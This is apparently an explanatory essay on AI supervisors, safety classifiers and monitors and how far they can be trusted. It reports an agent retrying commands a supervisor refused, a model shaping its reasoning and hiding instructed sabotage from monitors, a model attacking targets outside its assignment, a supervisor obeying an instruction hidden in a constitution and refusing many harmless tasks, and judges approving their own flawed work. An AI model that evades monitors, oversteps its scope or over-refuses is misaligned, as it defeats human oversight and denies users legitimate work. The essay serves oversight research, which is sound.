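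OpenAI's Auto-review supervises single commands and resembles Claude Code's auto mode. A second model checks certain commands and can refuse them, telling the agent not to try anything substantially similar. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol ignored that instruction in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while Astra never ignored it. A supervisor that can only block commands works much better when the agent accepts refusals, so its success depends partly on how the company trained the agent.

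### The limits that OpenAI reports

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. In one set of tests, a second model read Astra's work and answered questions about what Astra had done. OpenAI scored the results by combining the share of real problems the monitor recognised with the share of acceptable cases it cleared, so a monitor could not do well by flagging everything. Monitors that could read the whole session generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes less reasoning before it acts, and that reasoning often omits the evidence a monitor needs. Monitors that read only the actions did better with Astra, though partly because its violations were less well hidden in one test.

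Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers gave models problems to solve, along with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 hardly ever did (1.7%). A model with this ability could also use it to mislead a monitor, though following such an instruction isn't itself misconduct.

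OpenAI tested this danger more directly by telling Astra to carry out sabotage during an ordinary coding task and to hide it. A monitor that OpenAI built for the test, with access to the full session, caught almost every successful sabotage, but it was designed to miss as little as possible, with little attention to false alarms. Astra had some success in avoiding the priority level that pages the security team in the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses. The sessions apparently contained evidence of the sabotage, and the difficulty is detecting it without constantly paging people.

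These tests show what Astra can do when someone asks it to deceive, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks rules less often than its predecessor. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on Astra's training, for which it writes that there is "no substitute". It also promises not to let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. OpenAI doesn't state the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a later model had crossed it.

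### The standards that the companies apply

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires a supervisor to be more capable than the model it supervises. Anthropic has used classifiers built from Haiku, its small model, to guard the much stronger Claude Opus 4. In most of OpenAI's monitoring tests, GPT-5.6 Sol judged the newer and more capable Astra. Both companies do want the supervisor to be better at recognising violations, which they achieve by training it for that task or showing it more of the evidence.

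AI companies use stricter rules mostly when they first deploy a supervisor. OpenAI started with strict policies for its Safety Reasoner and a cautious monitor for its long-running agent, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad block on biology. Both companies later loosened these supervisors. Starting strict is sensible because a broad rule can make up for a lack of evidence about how well the supervisor judges. It works only if the company collects that evidence afterwards and counts misses as carefully as complaints about false alarms, since users don't complain when a supervisor lets their own requests through.

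The two companies' supervisors differ most in assurance. Anthropic has published breach counts, refusal rates and costs for its classifiers, and the number of hours people spent attacking them. OpenAI has published a favourable description of a small test of the monitor over its long-running agent. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people can disagree more easily about whether an agent overstepped than about whether a chatbot gave a forbidden answer. But OpenAI could still have reported how many misaligned actions it replayed and how many the monitor missed.

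### What outsiders can check

Outsiders took part in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic chose the questions, the grading method and the definition of a serious breach. *Constitutional Classifiers++* thanks the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but its breach counts come from Anthropic's own programme. The 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues prints its constitutions in full, so anyone can object to a rule, but leaves out some details of the method to keep the system secure.

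In Astra's case, outside testers examined the supervised system more than the supervisor. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. Apollo Research spent three days looking for deception and sabotage. In 41% of Apollo's samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not strong evidence either way. Both results, which OpenAI includes in the system card, help people decide how much supervision Astra needs, but they don't measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour.

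Outsiders can check gpt-oss-safeguard more thoroughly than the other supervisors because OpenAI lets anyone download it. A Yoruba-language forum could label 500 of its own posts, run the model on them and, within a day, count the harmless posts it flagged and the violations it missed. The result would not apply to the Safety Reasoner that OpenAI uses on its own products. That model scored higher on OpenAI's test, and outsiders can't download it.

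Publishing a supervisor also helps attackers, who can test attacks on their own copy until one works, without the company seeing the failed attempts. This risk is minor for a supervisor that enforces a forum's rule on fake reviews but serious for a classifier that guards information about chemical weapons. For such a classifier, the company could instead give a few independent institutes full access and let them publish the miss and false-alarm rates but not the successful attacks. The public would have to trust the institutes, but it would no longer have to rely only on the company's figures.

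## Supervisors whose rules the user chooses

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lets a developer write the policy that a classifier applies. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the person using the AI choose the rules. Its supervisor, called a superego after Freud's term for the conscience, checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The user picks one or more constitutions, such as a vegan diet, Jewish dietary law or suitability for a school, and sets how strictly the supervisor should apply each one, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). A "universal ethical floor", a set of rules against serious harm, applies whatever the user picks.

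The researchers have built a prototype that can supply constitutions to Anthropic's Claude models. They have also built an early version of a marketplace where people could publish constitutions and adapt each other's.

### A shopping plan

Suppose a user has a severe nut allergy and sets an allergy constitution to 5. She also prefers vegan food and sets a vegan constitution to 3. One agent searches for groceries and another pays for them. The first agent proposes a granola that contains honey and comes from a factory that handles nuts. Under the published procedure, the supervisor would do the following:

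1. It checks the plan against the floor. Buying granola breaks none of those rules, so the check continues. A violation here would block the plan at once.
2. It checks the plan against both constitutions and lists the violations. The factory breaks an allergy rule at level 5, and the honey breaks a vegan rule at level 3.
3. It blocks the plan because one of the violations is at level 5.

If the agent then proposes a nut-free granola with honey, only the level 3 violation remains, and the supervisor suggests a version with maple syrup instead. If the rules give unclear guidance, the supervisor asks the user. A plan with no violations goes to the agent that pays.

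The supervisor checks for level 5 violations before it checks for ambiguity, so if two constitutions at level 5 conflict and every plan breaks one of them, it will block every plan without asking the user which matters more. Watson and colleagues are developing a method that would multiply the importance of each rule by the severity of the violation and find the plan with the lowest total. That would also address the weakness of Neufeld's supervisor, which only counted broken rules.

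### What the benchmarks measured

Watson and colleagues plan several tests, including one involving a shopper with a nut allergy, but they report no results for that one. Their results come from two public sets of harmful requests. For the first, HarmBench, they used human-written jailbreaks, and a separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Supervised model | Harmful answers without the supervisor | Harmful answers with the supervisor |
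|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 14 of 120 (12%) | about 2 of 120 (2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 363 of 3,972 (9.1%) | 81 of 3,938 (2.1%) |
| GPT-4o | about 28 of 4,000 (0.7%) | 1 of 4,000 (0.025%) |

This test excluded Claude because the model already resisted nearly all of these jailbreaks, some of which were written for older models.

The second set, AgentHarm, gives agents tasks such as fraud and harassment. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the supervisor cut the average harm score from 0.277 to 0.0047, a reduction of 98.3%, and raised refusals from 52.6% to 99.4%. But AgentHarm also includes harmless tasks, and on these the supervisor raised Gemini's refusals from about 5% to about 75%. A first round of changes brought this down only to about 50%. A supervisor that refuses so many harmless tasks can easily stop most harmful ones, so the 98.3% reduction is not good evidence that it can tell harmful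 tasks from harmless ones.

Without the supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 72% of harmful tasks and 2.3% of harmless ones. An early version of the supervisor refused every harmful task but also 52.3% of harmless ones. With a revised floor, the supervisor refused 96.6% of harmful tasks, missing six of 176, and no more harmless ones than Claude refused alone.

Part of this improvement came from a looser rule in the revised floor, under which the supervisor assumes that a user who can access an account has permission to use it. The researchers also revised the floor after studying refusals on the same benchmark, so the supervisor might do worse on new tasks. One of the six misses was a request to search a doctor's email for people seeking illegitimate prescriptions and confirm the ones who had paid. The supervisor mistook this for fraud prevention.

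Some of the early refusals may have been justified. Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 refusals of supposedly harmless tasks and judged 11 appropriate, three debatable and five mistaken. One task, for example, looked like gift-card fraud. However, they were reviewing their own system, and even by their count about a quarter of the refusals were mistaken.

All of these benchmark runs used only the floor, so they provide no evidence that the vegan constitution would stop an agent from buying cheese, or that level 2 and level 4 would lead to different decisions.

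### Whether models can follow a user's rules

In an informal trial, Watson and colleagues loaded 28 constitutions at once and asked an agent to plan a picnic. The agent used only a few of them, and it justified its plan by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that nobody had written. The researchers suggest limiting how many constitutions a user can activate.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tests supervisors on custom rules more systematically. It gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. A rule against offering refunds falls outside the usual categories of harm. On the paper's 543 test conversations, Meta's LlamaGuard3 scored an F1 of only 13.1%, although Meta says it can handle harms that users define. *SingGuard* (2026) suggests this is because classifiers often learn to associate certain content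 with a fixed label, so adding a new policy to the prompt may not change their verdict. It therefore trains a classifier on the same content under different policies, determining the correct label for each policy.

General-purpose models also perform poorly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, asking which rules each conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and 12.9% when the policies also used invented concepts.

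The policies average about 20 rules each. A model that judged each rule correctly about 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 54% of the time, so the scores greatly understate accuracy on individual rules. The drop caused by exceptions matters more for personal constitutions, which contain many. For example, the superego's vegan constitution lets a user make exceptions for bivalves, such as mussels, or for second-hand leather.

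### Copewell's fixed rules

The developers of the mental-wellness service *Copewell* set its supervisor's rules. Four agents talk to users in different emotional states. One calms anxious users, for example, and another gently encourages users whose mood is low. The Ethics Supervisor monitors every conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it finds any, it overrides all four agents and sends a crisis reply that must acknowledge the user's distress and list local helplines. The developers fixed these elements in advance because they thought reliability mattered more than fluent conversation in a crisis.

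The paper reports that, in 50 scripted cases, the service refused all 20 requests for medical advice and detected all 30 crises. This is encouraging, but a supervisor that misses one crisis in 20 would still detect 30 in a row about a fifth of the time. The paper also reports that every escalation was appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the service tended to treat exaggerated expressions of frustration as crises.

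The test covered the whole service, including written instructions telling the agents not to act as therapists, so it doesn't show how much the supervisor contributed. *Copewell* reports no separate test of the supervisor's other duties, such as flagging medical claims and checking that the service handles data properly. Ten early users gave feedback on the service, but nobody outside the company has validated the safety tests, and the developers intend to sell the product.

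### The case for letting users choose

Šekrst, McHugh and Rodriguez Cefalù (2024) argue in *AI Ethics by Design* that a company that trains a model already builds some ethical view into it. Because people and organisations disagree about ethics, they think users should be able to see the rules and change them. A hospital and a bank need different rules, and someone with no technical training can write a rule such as "avoid conversation about religion". Two of the three authors work for Preamble, which sells guardrails of this kind, but their argument doesn't depend on that. The Etzionis' ethics bots, which follow their owners' preferences on matters the law leaves open, are based on a similar view.

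Šekrst and colleagues recognise the danger of treating every moral position as equally valid. They expect one user's guardrails to contradict each other only rarely. When that happens, the system could represent each guardrail as a vector, a direction in which it pushes the AI, and take a weighted average. If two equally weighted guardrails push in opposite directions, such as absolute privacy and full transparency, they cancel out and leave the system "ethically blind". Šekrst and colleagues would then switch to a fixed order of priority.

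They consider a partial conflict manageable, such as one where the two vectors have a dot product of −0.9. (For vectors of length 1, the dot product is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite.) But the average of two such vectors with dot product *d* has length

√((1 + *d*) / 2)

At −0.9 this is about 0.22, so even a partial conflict removes more than three-quarters of the guidance. Averaging is also a poor way to apply a prohibition, because a patient who forbids an agent to share her medical records wants none of them shared. The superego can block a plan for a single level 5 violation, which suits such rules better.

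### Delphi and the moral filter bubble

If users don't choose the rules, somebody else has to supply the moral judgments. The builders of Delphi, a program that answered everyday moral questions, tried to get them from the public. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi's training data, 1.7 million judgments that crowdworkers had made for earlier datasets. Delphi's makers acknowledged its American slant, and wrote on their website that it probably reflected the views of majority groups in the United States, such as people who are white, heterosexual and able-bodied.

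*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) compared Delphi's answers with psychological research on the values of different groups, and found that the answers matched most closely the values of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi's makers called the project diverse without giving evidence about the crowdworkers' ages, genders or backgrounds. Collecting more judgments from the same kinds of people would measure their opinions more precisely but would not remove the slant.

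Delphi could only give opinions, but a supervisor that enforced such opinions might stop an agent from asking a new acquaintance about his salary, a question that is rude in the United States but ordinary in some other places.

Perov and Perova argue in *Ethical AI* that a personal assistant that learns a user's moral beliefs respects her individuality, but can make her more confident in her own opinions and trap her in the "moral filter bubble" that Perov warned of in 2023. Its creators could correct this by adding other values, but that would impose their own morality on her, which Perov and Perova call paternalism. A general assistant such as Delphi carries the same risk, because people have to monitor it for prejudice and their own values affect what they correct.

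Paternalism is a greater danger with a supervisor than with these advisers, because a user cannot ignore a block. How much the filter bubble matters depends on what the supervised agent does. A vegan constitution for a shopping agent hides some foods, while a religious constitution for an agent that selects news could hide every criticism of that religion.

### Who sets the floor

Watson and colleagues argue that personalisation needs a fixed floor of rules because an AI that follows one person's values could amplify that person's worst impulses, such as self-harm or political extremism. Other people also need protection, because a user can accept risks for herself but cannot consent for someone she wants her agent to harass. The floor resembles Perov and Perova's negative ethics, which would also begin with a few bans that hardly anyone disputes.

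However, the universal ethical floor is less universal than its name suggests. It draws on the work of SaferAgenticAI.org, a group that involves one of the paper's authors. The developers also revised it to reduce false alarms, including by changing how it treats automated messages, and reasonable people disagree about how such messages should be treated.

Another experiment shows how much power the floor's editor has. Watson and colleagues hid an instruction in a constitution that told the supervisor to override requests on a certain topic and have the agent write a poem about trees. The supervisor complied at first but began to refuse after repeated attempts. When the researchers edited the floor to allow such overrides, it complied again. They interpret the refusals as a kind of intuitive suspicion, but a few informal trials are weak evidence for this, because a language model's behaviour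 can vary between runs.

The hidden instruction is a more practical concern, because users of the marketplace would install constitutions written by strangers. The floor would rule out a constitution that called for violence, but it might allow one that quietly steered every purchase to a particular shop. Watson and colleagues propose that users rate constitutions and flag bad ones, which would help only after somebody noticed the problem.

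For the floor, they suggest minimum human-rights standards, public oversight and a way for marginalised groups to challenge the rules. The Etzionis would prefer national law, but some countries' laws violate human rights, so a global service would still have to decide which laws to follow. Whoever sets the floor should at least publish it and every change to it, because users are bound by rules they cannot alter.

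### When the user can loosen the supervisor

Some supervisors have no fixed minimum standard. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform where each request can specify which kinds of harm to look for, such as violence or data leaks, and how sensitive the detection should be, from 0 to 1. An operator who switches off a category no longer has a supervisor for that kind of harm, so it makes little sense to say the supervisor meets a higher standard there than the system it supervises.

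The superego's scale is different because it loosens only rules that the user added. Changing the vegan constitution from 5 to 2 makes the rules less strict, but the supervisor still has to apply them correctly, just as a car's speed limiter should be equally accurate at 60 and 80 kilometres per hour. The lower setting may even require greater ability, because the supervisor can enforce an absolute ban on animal products with only a list of ingredients, but has to weigh a mild preference against price, taste and convenience. Watson and colleagues also think that the supervisor's abilities must roughly keep pace with the agent's, or the agent could outmanoeuvre it, though they did not test this.

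Adjustable settings can also make a supervisor less independent of the agent it supervises. If the software that runs the agent fills in the settings for each request, a faulty or manipulated agent might be able to lower its supervisor's sensitivity, so the operator should keep the settings where the agent cannot change them. Sometimes the user should not be able to change them either. Someone planning to harm himself might well switch off Copewell's crisis detection if he could, so its developers have good reason to keep control of that rule.

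## When the supervisor shares the faults of the model it checks

Suppose a model makes an error in 2% of its outputs, and its supervisor misses 5% of those errors. Uncaught errors then make up 0.1% of all outputs (2% × 5%), or 1,000 in a million. If the supervisor instead tends to make the same errors as the model, and so misses 60% of them, uncaught errors rise to 1.2% of outputs, or 12,000 in a million.

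Both supervisors could have a 5% miss rate on the same test, because a test set usually contains errors from many sources. Suppose it contains 1,000 errors, and only 40 are of the kind this model makes. If the second supervisor misses 24 of those 40 and 26 of the other 960, it misses 5% of all the errors but 60% of the kind this model makes. Someone who wants to use it to supervise this model needs to know the 60% rate.

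Two systems have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Engineers knew about this problem long before anyone used one language model to check another.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. The method delivers its full benefit only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests,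 the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But more than one program failed in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

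The published tables also contain a real counterpart to the invented supervisor. Program 8 failed in 323 of the million cases, a rate of 0.03%. Program 25, which a student at the other university had written, failed in 97 cases, and program 8 failed in 94 of those. Program 24 failed in 260 cases, and program 8 failed in none of them. As a check on program 25, program 8 would have supplied the right answer in only three of the cases where a check was needed, although comparing the outputs would still reveal an error whenever the two programs were wrong in different ways. Program 8's overall failure rate does not show how much its value as a check depends on the program it is checking.

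Some of the shared faults came from parts of the problem that people commonly misunderstand. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student checked for only one of these values. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, but the two comparisons can give different results when the computer rounds its numbers.

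Knight and Leveson studied one problem and fairly short programs. They concluded that several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that the method is useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need.

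According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again because language models write code so cheaply. But if one model writes every version, the versions will probably share more misconceptions than the students' programs did.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different language models also fail together, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

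| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose at random among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. The errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

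These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not miss rates. Suppose a supervisor checks answers against its own and is wrong on half of the questions that the model gets wrong. It would accept 30% of the model's errors with 60% agreement, compared with about 17% with random agreement.

Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to grade others without an answer key. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one, which inflated the scores of weaker models, particularly those from its own company. It also marked down models better than itself, because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong. A supervisor weaker than the model it checks can therefore miss the model's errors and also wrongly flag its best work.

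Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement won't do, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 81% of questions if their errors are independent. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

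Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns. Suppose the questions have four options and each model gives the right one an average probability of 60%. Independent models would agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4) / 3, or about 41%. If these two agree 65% of the time, κ is (0.65 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.4. Independent models score 0 and models in complete agreement score 1. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas an older measure counted them as agreement.

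The researchers then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, again without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the exam, which has an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

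They also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to supervise each new model with another of the same generation, though the evidence is a correlation and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

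All of this evidence concerns exam questions. A supervisor can often recognise a forbidden answer without being able to write it, so it won't necessarily fail whenever the chatbot does. Shared faults are more dangerous when both systems must answer the same question, such as whether a court ruling supports a tenant or whether a user has agreed to a deletion. Claude Code's classifier and the agent it checked both mistakenly took "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite a project's history.

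### Lenience towards its own outputs

A model that judges its own outputs may also treat them more leniently than other models' outputs of the same quality, which researchers call self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) made this effect widely known. Models rated their own texts higher than texts that human readers considered equally good, and the effect was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

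A strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where researchers can check which answer is right. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's, with the pair shown in both orders. On mathematics questions where only one answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own, so most of its self-preference was deserved. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer errors than weaker ones but tended to prefer their own wrong answers more often.

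Where no answer key exists, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments" in place of each answer's true quality and counts as bias only the amount by which the judge's score exceeds the gold judgment. A later replication of this method used the majority votes of three other language models as the gold judgments. Those models may share errors with the judge, so this control is weaker than checking the answer to an arithmetic problem.

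Even an answer key leaves another explanation open. A judge that cannot solve a problem may pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours that answer just as much, authorship has nothing to do with it. These are some of their results:

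| Judge and task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's equally bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. The last row comes from a rerun of the 2024 summary experiment. In the rerun, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's, though GPT-5, rather than people, decided which summaries were inferior. Some larger models kept a substantial preference for their own errors, although the first row is based on only 20 questions.

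Other results conflict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after accounting for real differences in quality and for two judges that gave inflated ratings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in judgments of medical answers by comparing a model's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Self-preference probably exists in some models and on some tasks, but it is much smaller than early measurements suggested.

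For someone choosing a supervisor, this correction changes the remedy more than the danger. If a model approves its own wrong answer because it can't do the sum, the error still gets through. The remedy is a judge that can do the sum, since hiding the author's name won't help.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same action both in the conversation where they had just taken it and in a fresh conversation where a user presented it. Across ten models, ratings were often more favourable in the model's own conversation, and a difference in quality cannot explain this because the action was identical. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and at 0 in its own. In one test, a model was five times as likely in its own conversation to approve code that had followed a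 malicious instruction planted in the files.

The lenience was greatest for bad work. When a model rated its own code in a fresh conversation, it scored a randomly chosen working piece higher than a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Telling the model outright that it was the author made little difference.

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions that people or other models produced, where the effect is weak or absent. A monitor can therefore perform better on the test than in actual use, much like the supervisor with the 5% average.

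### How much ability a supervisor needs

A more capable supervisor would solve some of the problems that defeat the model. To estimate how large a gap a weaker supervisor can manage, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent that is usually more capable. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

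guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − guard's score) / 400))

Equal players each win half the time. A guard whose score is 200 points lower wins 24% of games, and one 400 points lower wins 9%. These scores measure skill at one game, and the researchers found that general ability turns into such skill at different rates depending on the game and the role. For general ability they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table gives their estimates for an opponent that is 400 points ahead in general ability:

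| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As villagers, identify a hidden killer by discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a written simulation | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. A random player almost never wins the other games, so Debate's higher figure doesn't show that it is much safer.

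The games also differ in which side gains more from greater ability. In the main debate test, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did no better against the judge. In Backdoor Code, the opponent gained more than the guard, because stronger opponents more often wrote flaws that worked. They were no better at hiding those flaws, since guards were about as likely to spot a working flaw regardless of which opponent wrote it.

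The estimates already assume the best use of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and two steps that each succeed 80% of the time both succeed only 64% of the time. Adding a step helps only if the smaller gaps between models raise each step's chance of success enough to outweigh the added chance of failure. The calculation also assumes the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may not be. A fault that passes from one checker to the next would make them dependent.

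The percentages are extrapolated from simple games played by models that researchers had told to misbehave, so they don't measure the chance of controlling a real system. They do show that a supervisor can be good enough for one task and far too weak for another, even when the gap in general ability between it and the system it checks is the same. Narrow skill can make up for some of that gap. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have improved strong models with feedback from small, specialised checkers, and OpenAI's training of gpt-oss-safeguard to apply policies had a similar benefit.

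A more able supervisor can let through more errors than a weaker one if it shares more of the model's faults. The model discussed earlier errs in 2% of its outputs. A weaker supervisor that misses 15% of errors of every kind, including this model's, lets through errors in 0.3% of outputs. The stronger supervisor misses 5% of errors on average but 60% of this model's, so it lets through four times as many. Perov and Perova's demand for higher ethical abilities would favour the stronger supervisor if those abilities were measured by average miss rate.

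### Different models and different information

The usual remedy is to choose a supervisor from another model family. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this helps only somewhat. In the Hugging Face collection, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. Models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. In the HELM collection, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Choosing a different family also addresses judges' lenience towards related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports this lenience from several earlier studies, including one in which the judges had to follow a written rubric.

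A company can choose a supervisor better by measuring how much its errors overlap with those of the model it will check than by relying on brand names. It could collect a few hundred confirmed errors from that model, run each candidate supervisor on them and choose the one that misses the fewest, as long as it doesn't raise too many false alarms. This follows Kim and colleagues' advice to calibrate every pair of judge and model against known answers. The chosen supervisor may well do worse on average than its rivals. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either model.

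Giving the supervisor different information has stronger experimental support, at least in one form. Khullar and colleagues got better judgments from the same model by moving the action into a fresh conversation, which takes almost no extra work. Longer reasoning is less dependable. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced models' preference for their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results once they added their control, and Khullar and colleagues saw no consistent improvement. Removing the author's name does little, since telling judges who had written each answer slightly reduced self-preference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*.

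A fresh conversation removes the influence of what the model has just done but doesn't fill the gaps in its knowledge. If the model treats a repealed law as still in force, it will do so in every conversation. To catch that error, the supervisor needs evidence the model did not have, such as the current statute book.

### Simple rules and human samples

A simple rule can supply such evidence without any judgment. Code that fails its tests is faulty however highly a model rates it, and Khullar and colleagues used those tests as the standard that exposed the lenient ratings in their experiments. Some of the malicious instructions in the study led models to use software packages without specifying an exact version. A short program could find every such case in a standard list of packages, and it writes no code of its own that it might treat more leniently.

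Khullar and colleagues did not measure how much such rules would add to a model's judgment, and the benefit must depend on how many of the dangerous errors a rule can describe. Rules can also contain the fault they should catch. If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, a misunderstanding of the task may appear in both, and the faulty code will pass. The tests should come from a person or an independent specification. A rule must be very simple before it is reasonable to hope for the possibly perfect guard that Littlewood and Rushby describe.

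Human review of samples is the most direct way to discover that a supervisor shares a model's faults. People cannot read a million outputs, but they can read 500 that the supervisor approved. If the supervisor misses 5% of this model's errors, the sample has about a 40% chance of containing any. If it misses 60%, the sample will contain about six errors, and the chance that it contains none is roughly one in 400. A few days of careful reading could therefore distinguish the two supervisors described at the start of this section. The reviewers should choose the outputs at random, because a supervisor that also selects the sample will leave out the errors it misses.

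The reviewers must be able to recognise an error, which gets harder as models improve. Somewhat encouragingly, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better on difficult tasks than either the model alone or the same people without it. However, that result is from 2022, and reviewers who rely on an assistant related to the supervised model could adopt the same errors they are looking for.

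Random samples also rarely catch very rare violations. If one approved output in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 500 will miss it 99.5% of the time. A company can instead plant known violations in the traffic and count how many the supervisor catches, but it should take them from the supervised model's own failures. Violations invented by someone else would again measure the supervisor's average catch rate, rather than how often it catches this model's failures.

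## The arguments for holding overseers to higher standards

Perov and Perova state in one sentence that a supervisor must have higher ethical abilities than the AI it controls, so the reasons for a higher standard must come from elsewhere. Four are familiar from debates about human overseers: an overseer judges many cases, may be the last check before harm occurs, holds a position of trust, and looks like a hypocrite if she breaks the rules she enforces. Each gives some support for a higher standard, but none is mainly a reason to require greater ability.

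### Reach

A human moderator who misreads a rule gets it wrong in the few hundred posts she reads each day. A classifier that misreads it gets it wrong across the whole site. As an argument:

1. A supervisor applies the same judgment to everything it checks, so a fault recurs whenever the same kind of case comes up.
2. The more outputs it checks, the more harm the fault can do.
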